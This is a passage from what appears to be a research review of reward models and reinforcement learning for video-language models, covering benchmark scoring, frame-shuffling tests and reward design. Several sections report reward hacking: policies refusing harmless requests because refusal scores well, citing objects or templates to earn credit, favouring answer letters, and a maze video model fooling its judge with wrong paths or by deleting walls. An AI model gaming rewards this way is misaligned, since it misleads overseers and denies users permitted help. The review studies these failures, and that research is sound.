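With two trials, the coin must be right both times, which happens 25 percent of the time. With eight trials, it ties 4–4 in 70 of the 256 possible sequences (27.3 percent) and is right more often than wrong in half of the rest, so it passes 36.3 percent of the time. A pointwise model gives each response the same score every time, so it almost never ties, and one with random scores would pass half of the pairs at any $N$.

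The published accuracies, in percent, show the effect:

| Judge | Method | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDRM | Pointwise | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Pairwise | 52.8 | 59.4 | 62.9 |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | Pairwise | 54.2 | 59.3 | 62.6 |
| VideoGRM | Pairwise | 52.3 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Pointwise | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| UnifiedReward-3.0 | Pointwise | 54.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
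| UnifiedReward-3.0 | Pairwise | 40.0 | 48.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the base model | Pairwise | 39.0 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| R1-Reward | Pairwise | 34.3 | 42.2 | 49.8 |
| Flex-Judge | Pairwise | 26.2 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| Coin flip (calculated) | Pairwise | 25.0 | 31.3 | 36.3 |

Flex-Judge's accuracy stays within 1.5 points of a coin flip's at every $N$. It rises by 11 points between two trials and eight even though the model's judgements are close to random, so a rise with $N$ does not by itself show that voting improves a judge. For better judges, some of the rise is real. A judge that picks correctly 70 percent of the time on every pair would pass 49 percent of pairs with two trials and 81 percent with eight, because the majority vote corrects its occasional mistakes.

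Wei and colleagues report that VideoDRM surpasses GPT-5.2, but the gap of 0.9 points, or 19 pairs, is within sampling error even before any correction for ties. Ties were possible because the number of votes was even. A rough correction counts each tie as half right and assumes that $p$ varies from pair to pair according to a beta distribution fitted to each judge's accuracy at $N = 2$ and $N = 8$. This gives about 66 percent for GPT-5.2, 62 percent for VideoGRM and 58 percent for the base model. On this estimate, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of VideoDRM despite seeing only 16 frames, and VideoDRM's gain over its base model is nearer six points than the published 11.4. The pairwise version of UnifiedReward-3.0 would score about 60 percent and clearly beat its pointwise version instead of trailing it. These estimates assume that every vote was valid.

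Wei and colleagues say that judges trained only on text or image preferences fail to transfer to video, and cite scores below 50 percent for R1-Reward (49.8) and LLaVA-Critic-R1 (47.9). But under the rule, a coin flip would score well below both, so only Flex-Judge supports the claim.

### Measuring position bias

Showing the responses in both orders is meant to cancel position bias, which VURB measures as

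$$\text{PB} = \big|P(\text{prefers first}) - P(\text{prefers second})\big|$$

A judge that picks the first response 60 percent of the time has a position bias of 20 percent, and one that always picks it has a bias of 100 percent. The published values, with eight trials, are 20.1 percent for GPT-5.2, 22.2 percent for VideoGRM, 31.8 percent for the base model and 45.6 percent for Flex-Judge. Pointwise models have no position bias by design.

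The measured position bias falls as the number of trials $N$ grows for every pairwise judge, for example from 24.9 to 20.1 percent for GPT-5.2. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that voting reduces the bias, but repeating the trials does not change a judge's underlying bias, so the gap over all trials together should stay about the same. The fall suggests that they computed the gap for each pair and then took the average, in which case chance inflates the result, especially when $N$ is small. A judge that picked positions at random would show an average gap of 50 percent with two trials and 27 percent with eight.

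Voting limits how much position bias can distort a verdict. A judge that strongly favours the first response tends to split its votes, and VURB then counts the pair as an error.

### What the video pairs contributed

Wei and colleagues also trained both models on VUP-35K alone. All figures are percentages, with eight votes for the pairwise judges:

| Model and training data | General | Reasoning | Long video | Overall |
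|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.3 | 51.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| VideoDRM, VUP-35K only | 67.5 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| VideoDRM, with image pairs | 65.6 | 62.8 | 62.2 | 63.8 |
| VideoGRM, VUP-35K only | 54.8 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
| VideoGRM, with image pairs | 54.7 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.3 |

The discriminative model, VideoDRM, got almost all of its overall accuracy from the video pairs. On long videos, though, training on video pairs alone left VideoDRM little better than chance and the generative model, VideoGRM, below the base model. Adding image pairs raised accuracy on long videos by about ten points for VideoDRM and nine for VideoGRM. It is unclear why still images help most with the longest videos. For VideoGRM, the image pairs contributed 5.3 points overall and the video pairs only 1.6, so the group's term for the image data, "complementary supervision", understates how much the images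 contributed.

Training on the image pairs alone would show how much the video pairs add. Skywork-VL Reward allows a rough comparison, since it is also pointwise but was built for images and text. It scored 58.9 percent, five points below VideoDRM, though its older base model may account for some of that gap.

### Correct answers and human preferences

Every VURB label records which response reached the right answer. The three annotators could remove a pair of responses but not reverse its label, and they did not choose between the responses. Almost all VURB questions have a checkable answer. Zhang and colleagues say in *VideoRewardBench* that training still needs reward models for questions without one. VURB scores are most relevant to choosing among finished answers to factual questions when no answer key is available.

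Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over. On the human-labelled, long-form part of VideoRewardBench, VideoGRM agreed with the majority on 76.2 percent of pairs and VideoDRM on 73.9 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for the older IXC-2.5-Reward. These differences are small for a set of only 283 pairs, but the new models are at least as good as the best older judges. Their training on image preferences may partly explain this.

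Yang and colleagues test human preference more directly with MR²Bench-Video, which uses about 94,000 human judgements between answers from 19 models to 497 questions. People often contradicted one another, and the team had to remove 22 percent of the combined preferences to get a consistent ranking for each question. The model being tested must pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5 scored 50.1 percent, and the team's own 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 50.7 percent.

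Yang and colleagues ran the same judges on VideoRewardBench, where answer keys supply 59 percent of the labels. Across 17 judges, scores on VideoRewardBench have a correlation of 0.80 with scores on the human rankings. This leaves out LLaVA-Critic, whose verdicts were probably often invalid. Judges that recognise correct answers therefore tend to agree with people, as one would expect if stronger models are better at both. Even so, judges with similar scores on VideoRewardBench can differ on the human rankings. InternVL3-8B and IXC-2.5-Reward score 57.9 and 57.1 percent on VideoRewardBench, but 40.4 and 48.7 percent on the human rankings. VURB's labels depend even more on answer keys, and Wei and colleagues did not compare its scores with human rankings.

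### From a better judge to a better policy

VideoDRM and VideoGRM have been shown to help only in best-of-N sampling. On Video-Holmes, picking one of eight candidate answers with VideoDRM gave 63.5 percent accuracy and with VideoGRM 54.8 percent, compared with 44.7 percent without selection. Both beat a majority vote among the candidates. VideoDRM's lead here is better evidence that it is the stronger model than its lead on VURB, because it does not depend on VURB's voting rule.

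These percentages leave out questions on which the candidates were all right or all wrong. Every remaining set contains a correct answer, so a perfect judge would score 100 percent. VideoDRM achieved about a third of the possible gain. Over a whole test, the gain is smaller than 18.8 points. It would be 9.4 points if half of the questions had both right and wrong candidates. Video-Holmes is also a favourable test, because VUP-35K includes its training questions. On Video-MME, the improvement over a majority vote was modest, which Wei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

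They did not use either model as the reward for training a separate policy. They found that training a judge the way VideoGRM was trained, but on only VUP-35K, improved the judge's own question answering by 6.6 points on Video-Holmes. This suggests the training pairs are good, but it is little evidence of how a policy would respond to the judge's verdicts.

Researchers have trained policies with two other video judges, one of which is UnifiedReward. Wang, Zang and colleagues had LLaVA-Video-7B write ten answers to each question, used UnifiedReward to select a chosen and a rejected answer, and applied DPO to about 14,000 of these pairs. Accuracy on MSRVTT-QA rose from 52.8 to 65.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for DPO on the original ShareGPTVideo pairs. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests barely changed, rising from 63.3 to 63.5 percent on Video-MME and from 58.1 to 58.4 percent on LongVideoBench.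 A version of ChatGPT graded MSRVTT-QA, and UnifiedReward's training data included ChatGPT's scores, so the larger gain on MSRVTT-QA may partly reflect the kind of answer ChatGPT scores highly.

Yang and colleagues used their reward model in GRPO. It scores all the candidate answers in one pass, so it processes the video only once and runs up to 3.9 times as fast with four answers. Their policy, Molmo2-4B, gained 1.8 points on EgoSchema, a test of first-person videos, and 1.0 on LongVideoBench. A comparable reward model that scores each answer separately did worse on VideoRewardBench (60.8 against 64.3 percent), and training with it was unstable and often failed to converge. The reward model with the higher benchmark score also produced the better policy, but this is a single comparison between two different designs.

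*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports larger experiments on text. The benchmark scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with their results in best-of-16 sampling. In PPO training with 17 of them, the lowest-scoring reward models produced weak policies, but those with middling or higher scores all produced about equally good ones. High-scoring reward models built from a different base model than the policy often failed to help. If the same holds for video, VideoDRM may suit a Qwen3-VL policy better than one from another family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that during policy training, a reward model grades only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading.

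Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained the same text policy once with each of two generative judges whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of ability one policy improved and the other collapsed. The judge behind the collapse often picked the right response for a poor reason, such as preferring a comforting reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59 percent of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40 percent for the other judge. Across the judges in the study, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was only 0.22 to 0.38, but it rose to 0.92 to 0.96 when verdicts counted as correct only if their reasons were sound. The study covered only a handful of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against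 them.

This matters for VideoGRM, whose training rewards only the verdict. When Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that way, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent. Policies trained with the judge before and after this step had similar average scores, 59.1 and 59.4. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised the policy's average to 61.7. VideoDRM can't be checked this way because it gives no reasons.

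For images, even the link between reward benchmark scores and best-of-N results is uncertain. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained very small reward models on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL. Two of them tied on a reward benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in recognising invented content. Another, retrained on the policy's own mistakes, scored lower on every reward benchmark, yet using it to choose captions reduced a standard measure of invented objects by 5.1 points. Benchmarks for generated video can also disagree. Two UnifiedReward models that lead two established benchmarks score 53.1 and 48.5 percent in *IsoVRBench* when the clips differ only in frame order.

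A direct test for video would be to train the same policy several times, each time with a judge that has a different VURB score, and compare the resulting policies on questions that none of the judges had graded.

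## Whether the training makes models watch the video, 2026

A video-language model usually answers more questions correctly after reinforcement learning. It may have learned how to use the video better, which answers tend to be right, or how to write an answer that the grading program can read. In 2026, several groups tried to determine which of these it had learned by altering the frames and repeating the questions.

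In a shuffled test, the model receives the same frames in random order. In a blind test, it receives black frames or none, so its score shows how much it gets right without visual evidence. That score has to be compared with the score expected from guessing.

Researchers also measure the effect of shuffling frames in two ways. Some report the share of answers that stay the same, and others subtract accuracy on shuffled frames from accuracy on ordered frames. If shuffling makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, twenty answers have changed but the difference in accuracy is zero.

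### A jump after sixteen steps

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with GRPO, rewarding only the correct answer and the right format. At many points during training, the model answered 640 multiple-choice questions it had not been trained on, taken from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday web videos. It answered each one twice, first with the frames in order and then with them shuffled.

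For about the first 16 steps, the model gave the same answer both times on 75 to 78 percent of the questions. The share rose steeply between steps 16 and 24, then levelled off at about 91 percent. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps and reached 90 percent. With 640 questions, the sampling error is under two points, which is too small to explain the rise.

Xu interprets it as the moment when the policy stops watching the video and starts to rely on a visual shortcut, but there are at least two other explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a policy's answers more stable under any disturbance, even those unrelated to order. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) saw this in a smaller model in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*. When they blacked out random patches of the video, 7.7 percent of the model's correct answers became wrong before reinforcement learning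 and 3.6 percent after. Accuracy may also have risen during the same steps, which would have given the policy more right answers to repeat. A blind test at each point would have shown whether the policy still needed the frames.

### A penalty for answers that survive shuffling

Xu next tried to prevent the shortcut by changing the reward:

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for the right format. The penalty term $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and the policy gives the same answer when the frames are shuffled. The strength $\lambda$ was 0, 1 or 2.

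At strength 1, a response in the right format earns $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ if its answer is correct and changes after shuffling, $0.9 + 0.1 - 1 = 0$ if its answer is correct and stays the same, and 0.1 if its answer is wrong. At strength 2, a correct answer that stays the same earns −1. When a single frame is enough to answer the question, shuffling should not change a correct answer, so the policy gets a higher reward for a wrong one.

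GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so even this small difference produces large advantages. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and survive shuffling, and the other four are wrong. At a penalty strength of 1, each correct response gets a reward of 0 and each wrong one gets 0.1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are −1 for correct responses and +1 for wrong ones. Without the penalty, these signs would be reversed and the sizes would be the same. If all eight responses are correct and survive, the rewards tie and the policy learns nothing, so the penalty does harm on questions that the policy sometimes gets wrong.

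More generally, let $s$ be the probability that a correct answer survives shuffling. Its average reward is $1 - \lambda s$, which exceeds the 0.1 for a wrong answer only if

$$s < \frac{0.9}{\lambda}$$

The limit is 90 percent at strength 1 and 45 percent at strength 2. At any strength below 0.9, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but Xu tested no strengths between 0 and 1.

Once the runs had levelled off, the share of unchanged answers was 91 percent at strength 0, 67 percent at strength 1 and 48 percent at strength 2. Accuracy was 82, 61 and 55 percent. Xu also gives the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged, and the other three groups follow by subtraction:

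| Answer to the ordered frames | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unchanged by shuffling | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct, changed by shuffling | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong, unchanged by shuffling | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong, changed by shuffling | 5% | 19% | 35% |

Much of what the penalty taught looks like instability. In the table, the share of answers that changed after shuffling grew by 43 points between penalty strengths 0 and 2. Only 13 of those points come from correct answers, which is what better use of order would produce. The other 30 come from wrong answers that changed. Xu gives a more favourable explanation, arguing that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part.

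### Does the penalty punish sound answers?

The training probably penalizes many correct answers that don't depend on the order of the frames. Xu chose questions about the order or progression of events, where shuffling should matter, but a question can mention time and still be answerable without knowing the order. For example, one NExT-QA question asks what a baby does as the dog walks away at the start, and the answer is that it crawls to the dog. A frame of the baby crawling towards the dog supports that answer wherever it appears in the sequence. Even before the jump, the model gave the same answer to about three quarters of the questions when the frames were shuffled.

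Sadhu and Cooper raise the same objection to shuffling in general. They propose giving credit for order only on questions whose correct answer would change if the events happened in a different, equally plausible order. The paired clips in CounterVid, which show two actions in both orders, come close to this. T-GRPO gives its bonus even when order makes no difference, which is the opposite fault to that of Xu's penalty.

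### Early and late penalties

To test whether timing matters, Xu took versions of the unpenalised policy from before, during and after the jump and trained each for 50 more steps with the penalty at strength 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60 percent in the early version, ended at about 74 to 78 percent in the middle one and stayed between 78 and 88 percent in the late one. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention.

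The evidence for such a window is thin, because each starting point had only one run and the late version began about 15 points higher than the early one. Another of Xu's runs fits the idea poorly. With the penalty at strength 1 from the first step, the share of unchanged answers still climbed to about 89 percent before falling to 67 percent over 150 steps. An early penalty therefore did not reliably prevent the jump, and a policy could recover from it with more training. The late version might also have recovered if it had trained for more than 50 steps.

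Starting early with a mild penalty may still be sensible. All of these results, however, come from one model and one form of penalty.

### Four models, with and without frames

Sadhu and Cooper included the blind test that Xu's study lacks. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, for 1,200 steps each with GRPO and LoRA. They compared three kinds of training data:

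- **Synthetic questions** came from CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. The questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects.
- **Self-supervised tasks** used real videos and needed no human answers. The model restored shuffled groups of frames to their order, judged whether a clip ran forwards, or picked the frame that came next.
- **Mixed data** alternated between the two.

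All four models trained on the synthetic questions, and the three Qwen models also trained on the other two kinds of data. The main test had 105 CLEVRER questions with four options and one correct answer. The table shows accuracy before and after training on synthetic questions alone:

| Model | Ordered frames | Shuffled frames | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1 → 41.9% | 40.0 → 42.9% | 17.1 → 27.6% |
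| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2 → 35.2% | 20.0 → 22.9% | 4.8 → 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 → 63.8% | 67.6 → 66.7% | 16.2 → 31.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.6 → 30.5% | 10.5 → 30.5% | 18.1 → 23.8% |

With training, the 8B model gained 4.8 points when given ordered frames (95 percent confidence interval −5.6 to 15.1) and 10.5 points when given no frames (0.9 to 20.6). The difference between its scores with and without frames fell from 20 points before training to about 14 afterwards.

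The gains without frames may come largely from models learning to name an option, rather than learning to guess from the wording. Random guessing gets 25 percent. Before training, every model scored below that without frames, and two scored below it even with frames, probably because many of their responses contained no valid answer. After training, no model did better without frames than the 31.4 percent it would get by always choosing option C. Sadhu and Cooper list formatting among the possible causes, but the records of these runs don't show how many answers were valid.

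The training labels may also have encouraged the model to favour later answer letters. When a CLEVRER question had several correct options, the conversion program kept only the last one. In a sample of 300 test questions, 195 had more than one correct option, and the program's answer was D in 52 percent of cases. If the training questions were similar, the policy often received no reward for a correct answer and could raise its reward by choosing later letters. Always choosing D would score 26.7 percent on the 105 test questions, almost exactly the 8B model's blind score after training.

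The 4B model's results are more encouraging. It gained 19 points with ordered frames and only 2.9 with shuffled ones, so after training it scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. This is one of three clear advantages for ordered frames among the 41 combinations tested, and chance alone would produce about two. All three came from the 4B model, one of them before training. The 4B model also gained 20 points without any frames, so part of its improvement was probably in the format too.

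Self-supervised training on frame order did not make the models use that order on CLEVRER. After the training, the 4B model scored 50.5 percent on ordered frames, its best result, and 49.5 percent on shuffled ones. The 7B and 8B models also scored about the same on ordered and shuffled frames.

### Losses on real video

Training only on synthetic questions made the 8B model much worse at answering questions about real videos. On 300 NExT-QA questions about time, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 44.0 percent. The model got 95 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got 15 right that it had missed. On a selection from MVBench, accuracy fell by 25.2 points, with declines in all nine kinds of task. Accuracy at putting characters in order of appearance fell from 85.3 to 11.8 percent. A score that low suggests that the model was giving invalid answers or consistently favoring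 certain answer letters, and not only that it understood video less well.

With mixed data, the same model lost only 2.7 points on NExT-QA, and the interval includes zero. Sadhu and Cooper also tried a fourth recipe, on this model only, which added real NExT-QA questions to the synthetic ones. It limited the losses to 1.0 point on NExT-QA and 2.3 on MVBench. Because the number of training steps stayed the same, the model practised on fewer synthetic questions under both remedies. It is therefore unclear whether the real videos helped or the model just had less exposure to CLEVRER.

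The damage is also far from universal. After synthetic training, the 4B model gained 2.7 points on NExT-QA and 8.2 on MVBench, and Gemma gained 22.2 on MVBench. Whether accuracy rises or falls can depend on the answer format. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on CLEVRER alone. Its NExT-QA accuracy rose from 73.0 to 75.0 percent when it chose among lettered options, but fell from 59.5 to 52.2 percent on the same questions when it had to accept or reject each option separately.

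### The same steps with supervised fine-tuning

In a separate experiment, Sadhu and Cooper compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning under better-controlled conditions. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B three times with each method, for 1,200 updates per run, using only questions with one correct option. On new CLEVRER questions, accuracy was 60.67 percent before training, 71.33 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67.44 percent after GRPO. GRPO therefore scored 3.89 points lower than supervised fine-tuning (interval 0.45 to 7.36). Every response contained a valid answer, so formatting cannot explain the gap. GRPO also increased the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames by 2.78 points less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

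On real videos, GRPO trailed by 7.89 points on NExT-QA and 4.14 on MVBench. These gaps almost disappeared on questions where both methods produced a valid answer, with GRPO 0.75 points ahead on NExT-QA and 0.58 behind on MVBench. After GRPO, about one in ten NExT-QA responses had no valid answer.

The experiment is evidence against using GRPO to teach models CLEVRER, but it did not test one of GRPO's main uses, improving written reasoning, because the models had to answer directly in at most 64 tokens.

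### A collapse in small models

In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (May 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues reported that rewarding only the outcome can make a small model worse at reasoning. They divided the answer options in CLEVRER's counterfactual questions into inferential and observational ones. Suppose a cube stops a cylinder from hitting a sphere, and the question asks what would happen without the cube. An option about the cylinder hitting the sphere is inferential, because the collision never happens in the video and the model has to infer it. An option about two objects that the cube never affects is observational, because the model can ignore the "what if" and report what the video shows. Wu and colleagues classed 74 percent of the training data as observational.

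Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 1,000 of these questions. Its accuracy on inferential options fell from 73.9 to 63.1 percent, while its accuracy on observational ones stayed level or rose. The 7-billion-parameter model was less affected. They conclude that the policy unlearned reasoning because the reward rarely required it.

A blind test would not detect this shortcut, because the model may watch the video carefully and still answer the wrong question.

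Their remedy starts with a deliberately bad model. They delete the "what if" condition from 500 questions and train a "bias model" to answer what remains. The main policy then trains with GRPO plus a term that rewards it for differing from the bias model:

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{bias}})$$

Here $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ is the usual clipped objective without its KL penalty. Accuracy on counterfactual questions with a single answer rose from 44.7 percent before training to 79.1 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for ordinary GRPO.

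The control experiments only partly support the explanation. When Wu and colleagues pulled the policy towards the bias model instead of pushing it away, the policy still scored 74.3 percent, so about two thirds of the gain over ordinary GRPO did not depend on avoiding the shortcut. Pushing the policy away from a good video model gave 75.4 percent. The direction mattered more on MMVU, the test of expert knowledge. Pushing away from the bias model gave 56.8 percent there and pulling towards it gave 52.6 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for ordinary GRPO.

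### The failed reproduction

In November, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained the same base model on 1,500 CLEVRER questions, again rewarding only the answer and format. They used LoRA and two mixes of questions, and accuracy rose on every question type with both. It rose from 70 percent to 94–96 percent on questions about causes, and from 71 to 82 percent on counterfactual questions. The gap between accuracy with the video and accuracy with black frames grew from 28 points to 47–50, so the trained models depended more on the video. A second base model, InternVL3-2B, did not collapse either, although a run with a higher learning rate became unstable and they excluded it.

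They say they failed to reproduce the collapse under different conditions, which they describe as "not a refutation". Their set-up differed in its use of LoRA, its prompt and its starting point, and they didn't test which difference mattered.

The two results may not conflict. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report accuracy by type of question, without separating inferential from observational options. In the test by Wu and colleagues, just under 10 percent of options are inferential, so a fall of 10.8 points on them lowers the overall score by about one point. A gain on the other options would easily hide that fall, as it did in the original experiment, where accuracy on whole questions rose by 20 points. The reproduction makes a general loss of ability unlikely, but to settle whether accuracy falls on inferential options, someone would have to score the LoRA-trained models on those options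 alone.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tested the model that Wu and colleagues released. It scored 85 percent on counterfactual questions, slightly above ordinary GRPO's 82 percent. On questions about causes, it scored 82 percent, well below ordinary GRPO's 94 to 96 percent. It had been trained only on counterfactual questions, which probably explains part of that gap.

### Rewards that never check the picture

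A policy can also neglect visual evidence because nothing in the reward depends on it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with still images in July. Most of their questions were requests about an image that a model should either answer or refuse. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes and had a much larger Qwen3-VL model decide which responses exploited the reward. They describe three types of exploitation:

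- In **decision hacking**, the policy refuses harmless requests because refusing pays well.
- In **evidence hacking**, it mentions objects to earn credit for visual evidence without basing its answer on them.
- In **reward-form hacking**, it repeats a template that scores highly whatever the image shows.

The simplest reward, which the group calls "outcome-only", checked only whether the policy refused, not what else it said. For requests of uncertain risk, a refusal earned 2 points and an answer 0.5. The smallest model exploited this reward in 42.6 percent of its responses, and in 48.1 percent when training and testing included uncertain cases. The name is misleading here because outcome-only rewards in video training do compare the answer with a key.

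Adding credit for words that match a reference answer reduced the rate from 42.6 to 25.5 percent. With the same reward, the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, still had the problem, at a lower rate of 11.9 percent.

Checking for visual evidence by keyword slightly raised the rate of hacks. The policy earned points for naming things on a list of what the image contained, and the smallest model's rate rose from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. With only 320 test questions, this rise could be chance, but the rate rose at all four model sizes. When a vision-language model instead judged whether the answer was based on the image, the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of evidence it covers. But they tested the keywords on safety requests and the judge on questions about charts, so the two results are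 not directly comparable. The same model also judged the chart answers during training and identified the hacks afterwards.

The amount of reward hacking also depended on the algorithm. With a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 48 to 53 percent of responses were hacks after GRPO, and 67 to 68 percent after RLOO, a related method that compares each response with the average of the others. GRPO learned more slowly from this reward, which helped because the reward was wrong but would be a drawback with a correct one.

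### A judge that passed the wrong path

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate videos of a ball moving through a maze. A rule-based reward worked, but a learned judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, failed when used to watch each video and score whether it solved the maze.

Before reinforcement learning, the ball followed the exact shortest path in 33.3 percent of ordinary mazes. Training with the judge lowered this to 11.1 percent. The policy had learned to move the ball smoothly along wrong paths, and the judge scored these videos highly. In one case, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches and wrote that it had none.

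The rule-based reward tracked the ball and compared its path with the known solution. Rewarding only an exact match raised the share of exact paths to 58.3 percent, and adding credit for each correct step from the start raised it to 61.1 percent.

Rule-based rewards also had loopholes. A policy could improve its path score by removing walls from the maze partway through the video, so Liu and colleagues added a term that compares the background of later frames with that of the first frame. Even with that term, the measure of how well the maze stayed intact fell from 94.1 to 73.0 percent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On mazes with curved paths, the share of exact solutions fell from 56.9 to 47.9 percent.

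## Rewards for reasoning steps and cited evidence, 2026

An outcome reward gives full marks to any response with the right final answer, regardless of its reasoning. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang and colleagues show Video-R1 answering a structural engineering question correctly after discussing the wording of all four options without mentioning the video. In *Video-R2*, Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2025) give an example of two models whose reasoning contradicts their answer. When asked how many transactions Visa handles in a day, both models reasoned to option A but chose option E.

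*VideoVera* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video reasoning models on questions with known correct steps. The models picked the right option 33 to 36 percent of the time, but only 5 to 8 percent of their responses had the right option and every step correct. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses and some from strict marking, since one missing step counts as a failure.

One remedy is to reward reasoning that agrees with the answer. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) does this for visual spatial reasoning and also rewards reasoning that matches the image. The share of inconsistent responses fell from 26.1 to 1.7 percent, and accuracy was 2 percent higher than with standard GRPO. However, in *GRPO-CARE* (2025), a variant that regenerated the answer from the reasoning made responses much more consistent but lowered overall performance.

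Reasoning can agree with the answer and still misdescribe the video, so other methods grade the reasoning steps. *VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write down what it observes before it reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reads the observations, the question and the correct answer, and judges whether the observations are enough to answer the question. Claude does not receive the video, so an invented observation can earn the reward if it supports the right answer. Three methods from 2026 do not use such a judge.

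### Continuing from each step

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, published a method in June that grades a step by what the policy can do next. The policy writes its reasoning as separate steps. After each one, it starts again from that point and finishes the response four times. The step's score $c_i$ is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, and the process reward is the average over the $K$ steps, counting at most six:

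$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

Suppose a response has four steps, with four continuations from each, and the numbers of correct continuations are 2, 3, 4 and 1. The steps score 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 0.25, and the reward is their average, 0.625. If the average were below 0.5, the response would get no reward and would lose a small bonus for using more steps.

From the scores, the fourth step appears to have gone wrong, but GRPO receives only their average, so it gives that step the same advantage as the good third one. The average also depends on how easy the question is. If the policy can usually guess the answer from the wording, nearly every step gets a high score, including false or irrelevant ones. The change from one score to the next would better measure what a step contributes.

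Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,250 questions, after a supervised stage that taught it to write separate steps. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Supervised stage only | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Outcome reward | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
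| Both rewards | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Process reward | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

Training with the process reward alone gave the highest scores on all four tests, on average 2.2 points above the outcome reward. Almost half of that advantage comes from VideoMathQA. The scores there are consistent with a test of 420 questions, so the gain would be 16 more correct answers. The scores have no margins of error.

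Training with the process reward also used far more generated text. At four continuations per step, four responses with six steps each need 96 continuations, while the outcome reward needs only the four responses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the extra sampling, but they don't compare their method with outcome-only training that samples a similar number of responses. The step scores are noisy even with four continuations. If the policy succeeds half the time from a given step, that step scores 0 or 1 one time in eight.

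### Rewarding use of the likely evidence

The second method, also from June, grades which frames a response seems to draw on. In *Reasoning as Intersection*, Liu and colleagues estimate where the evidence is from the video and the question, without human labels. Every sampled frame gets a small base weight. It gets more if the picture changes sharply there, as at a cut, and more again if an image-text model ranks it among the frames closest to the question:

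$$w_i = 0.1 + 1.0\,s_i + 3.0\,m_i, \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 for a frame at a scene change and $m_i$ is 1 for a frame that matches the question. A frame with both properties has 41 times the weight of a frame with neither.

The method then measures how similar the model's internal representation of each frame is to its representation of the response. A softmax turns these similarities into shares $u(i)$, and the reward is

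$$R_{\text{cf}} = \sum_i P(i)\,u(i)$$

This reward has a weight of 3 in the total reward, alongside rewards for accuracy, format, length and frame order, and a response can receive it even if the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging agreement between the two distributions, but a perfect match does not maximise it. For example, if three frames have $P$ equal to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a response that draws on them in exactly those proportions gets a reward of 0.38, while one that draws only on the first frame gets 0.5. The formula therefore rewards concentrating on one frame, which some video models already do.

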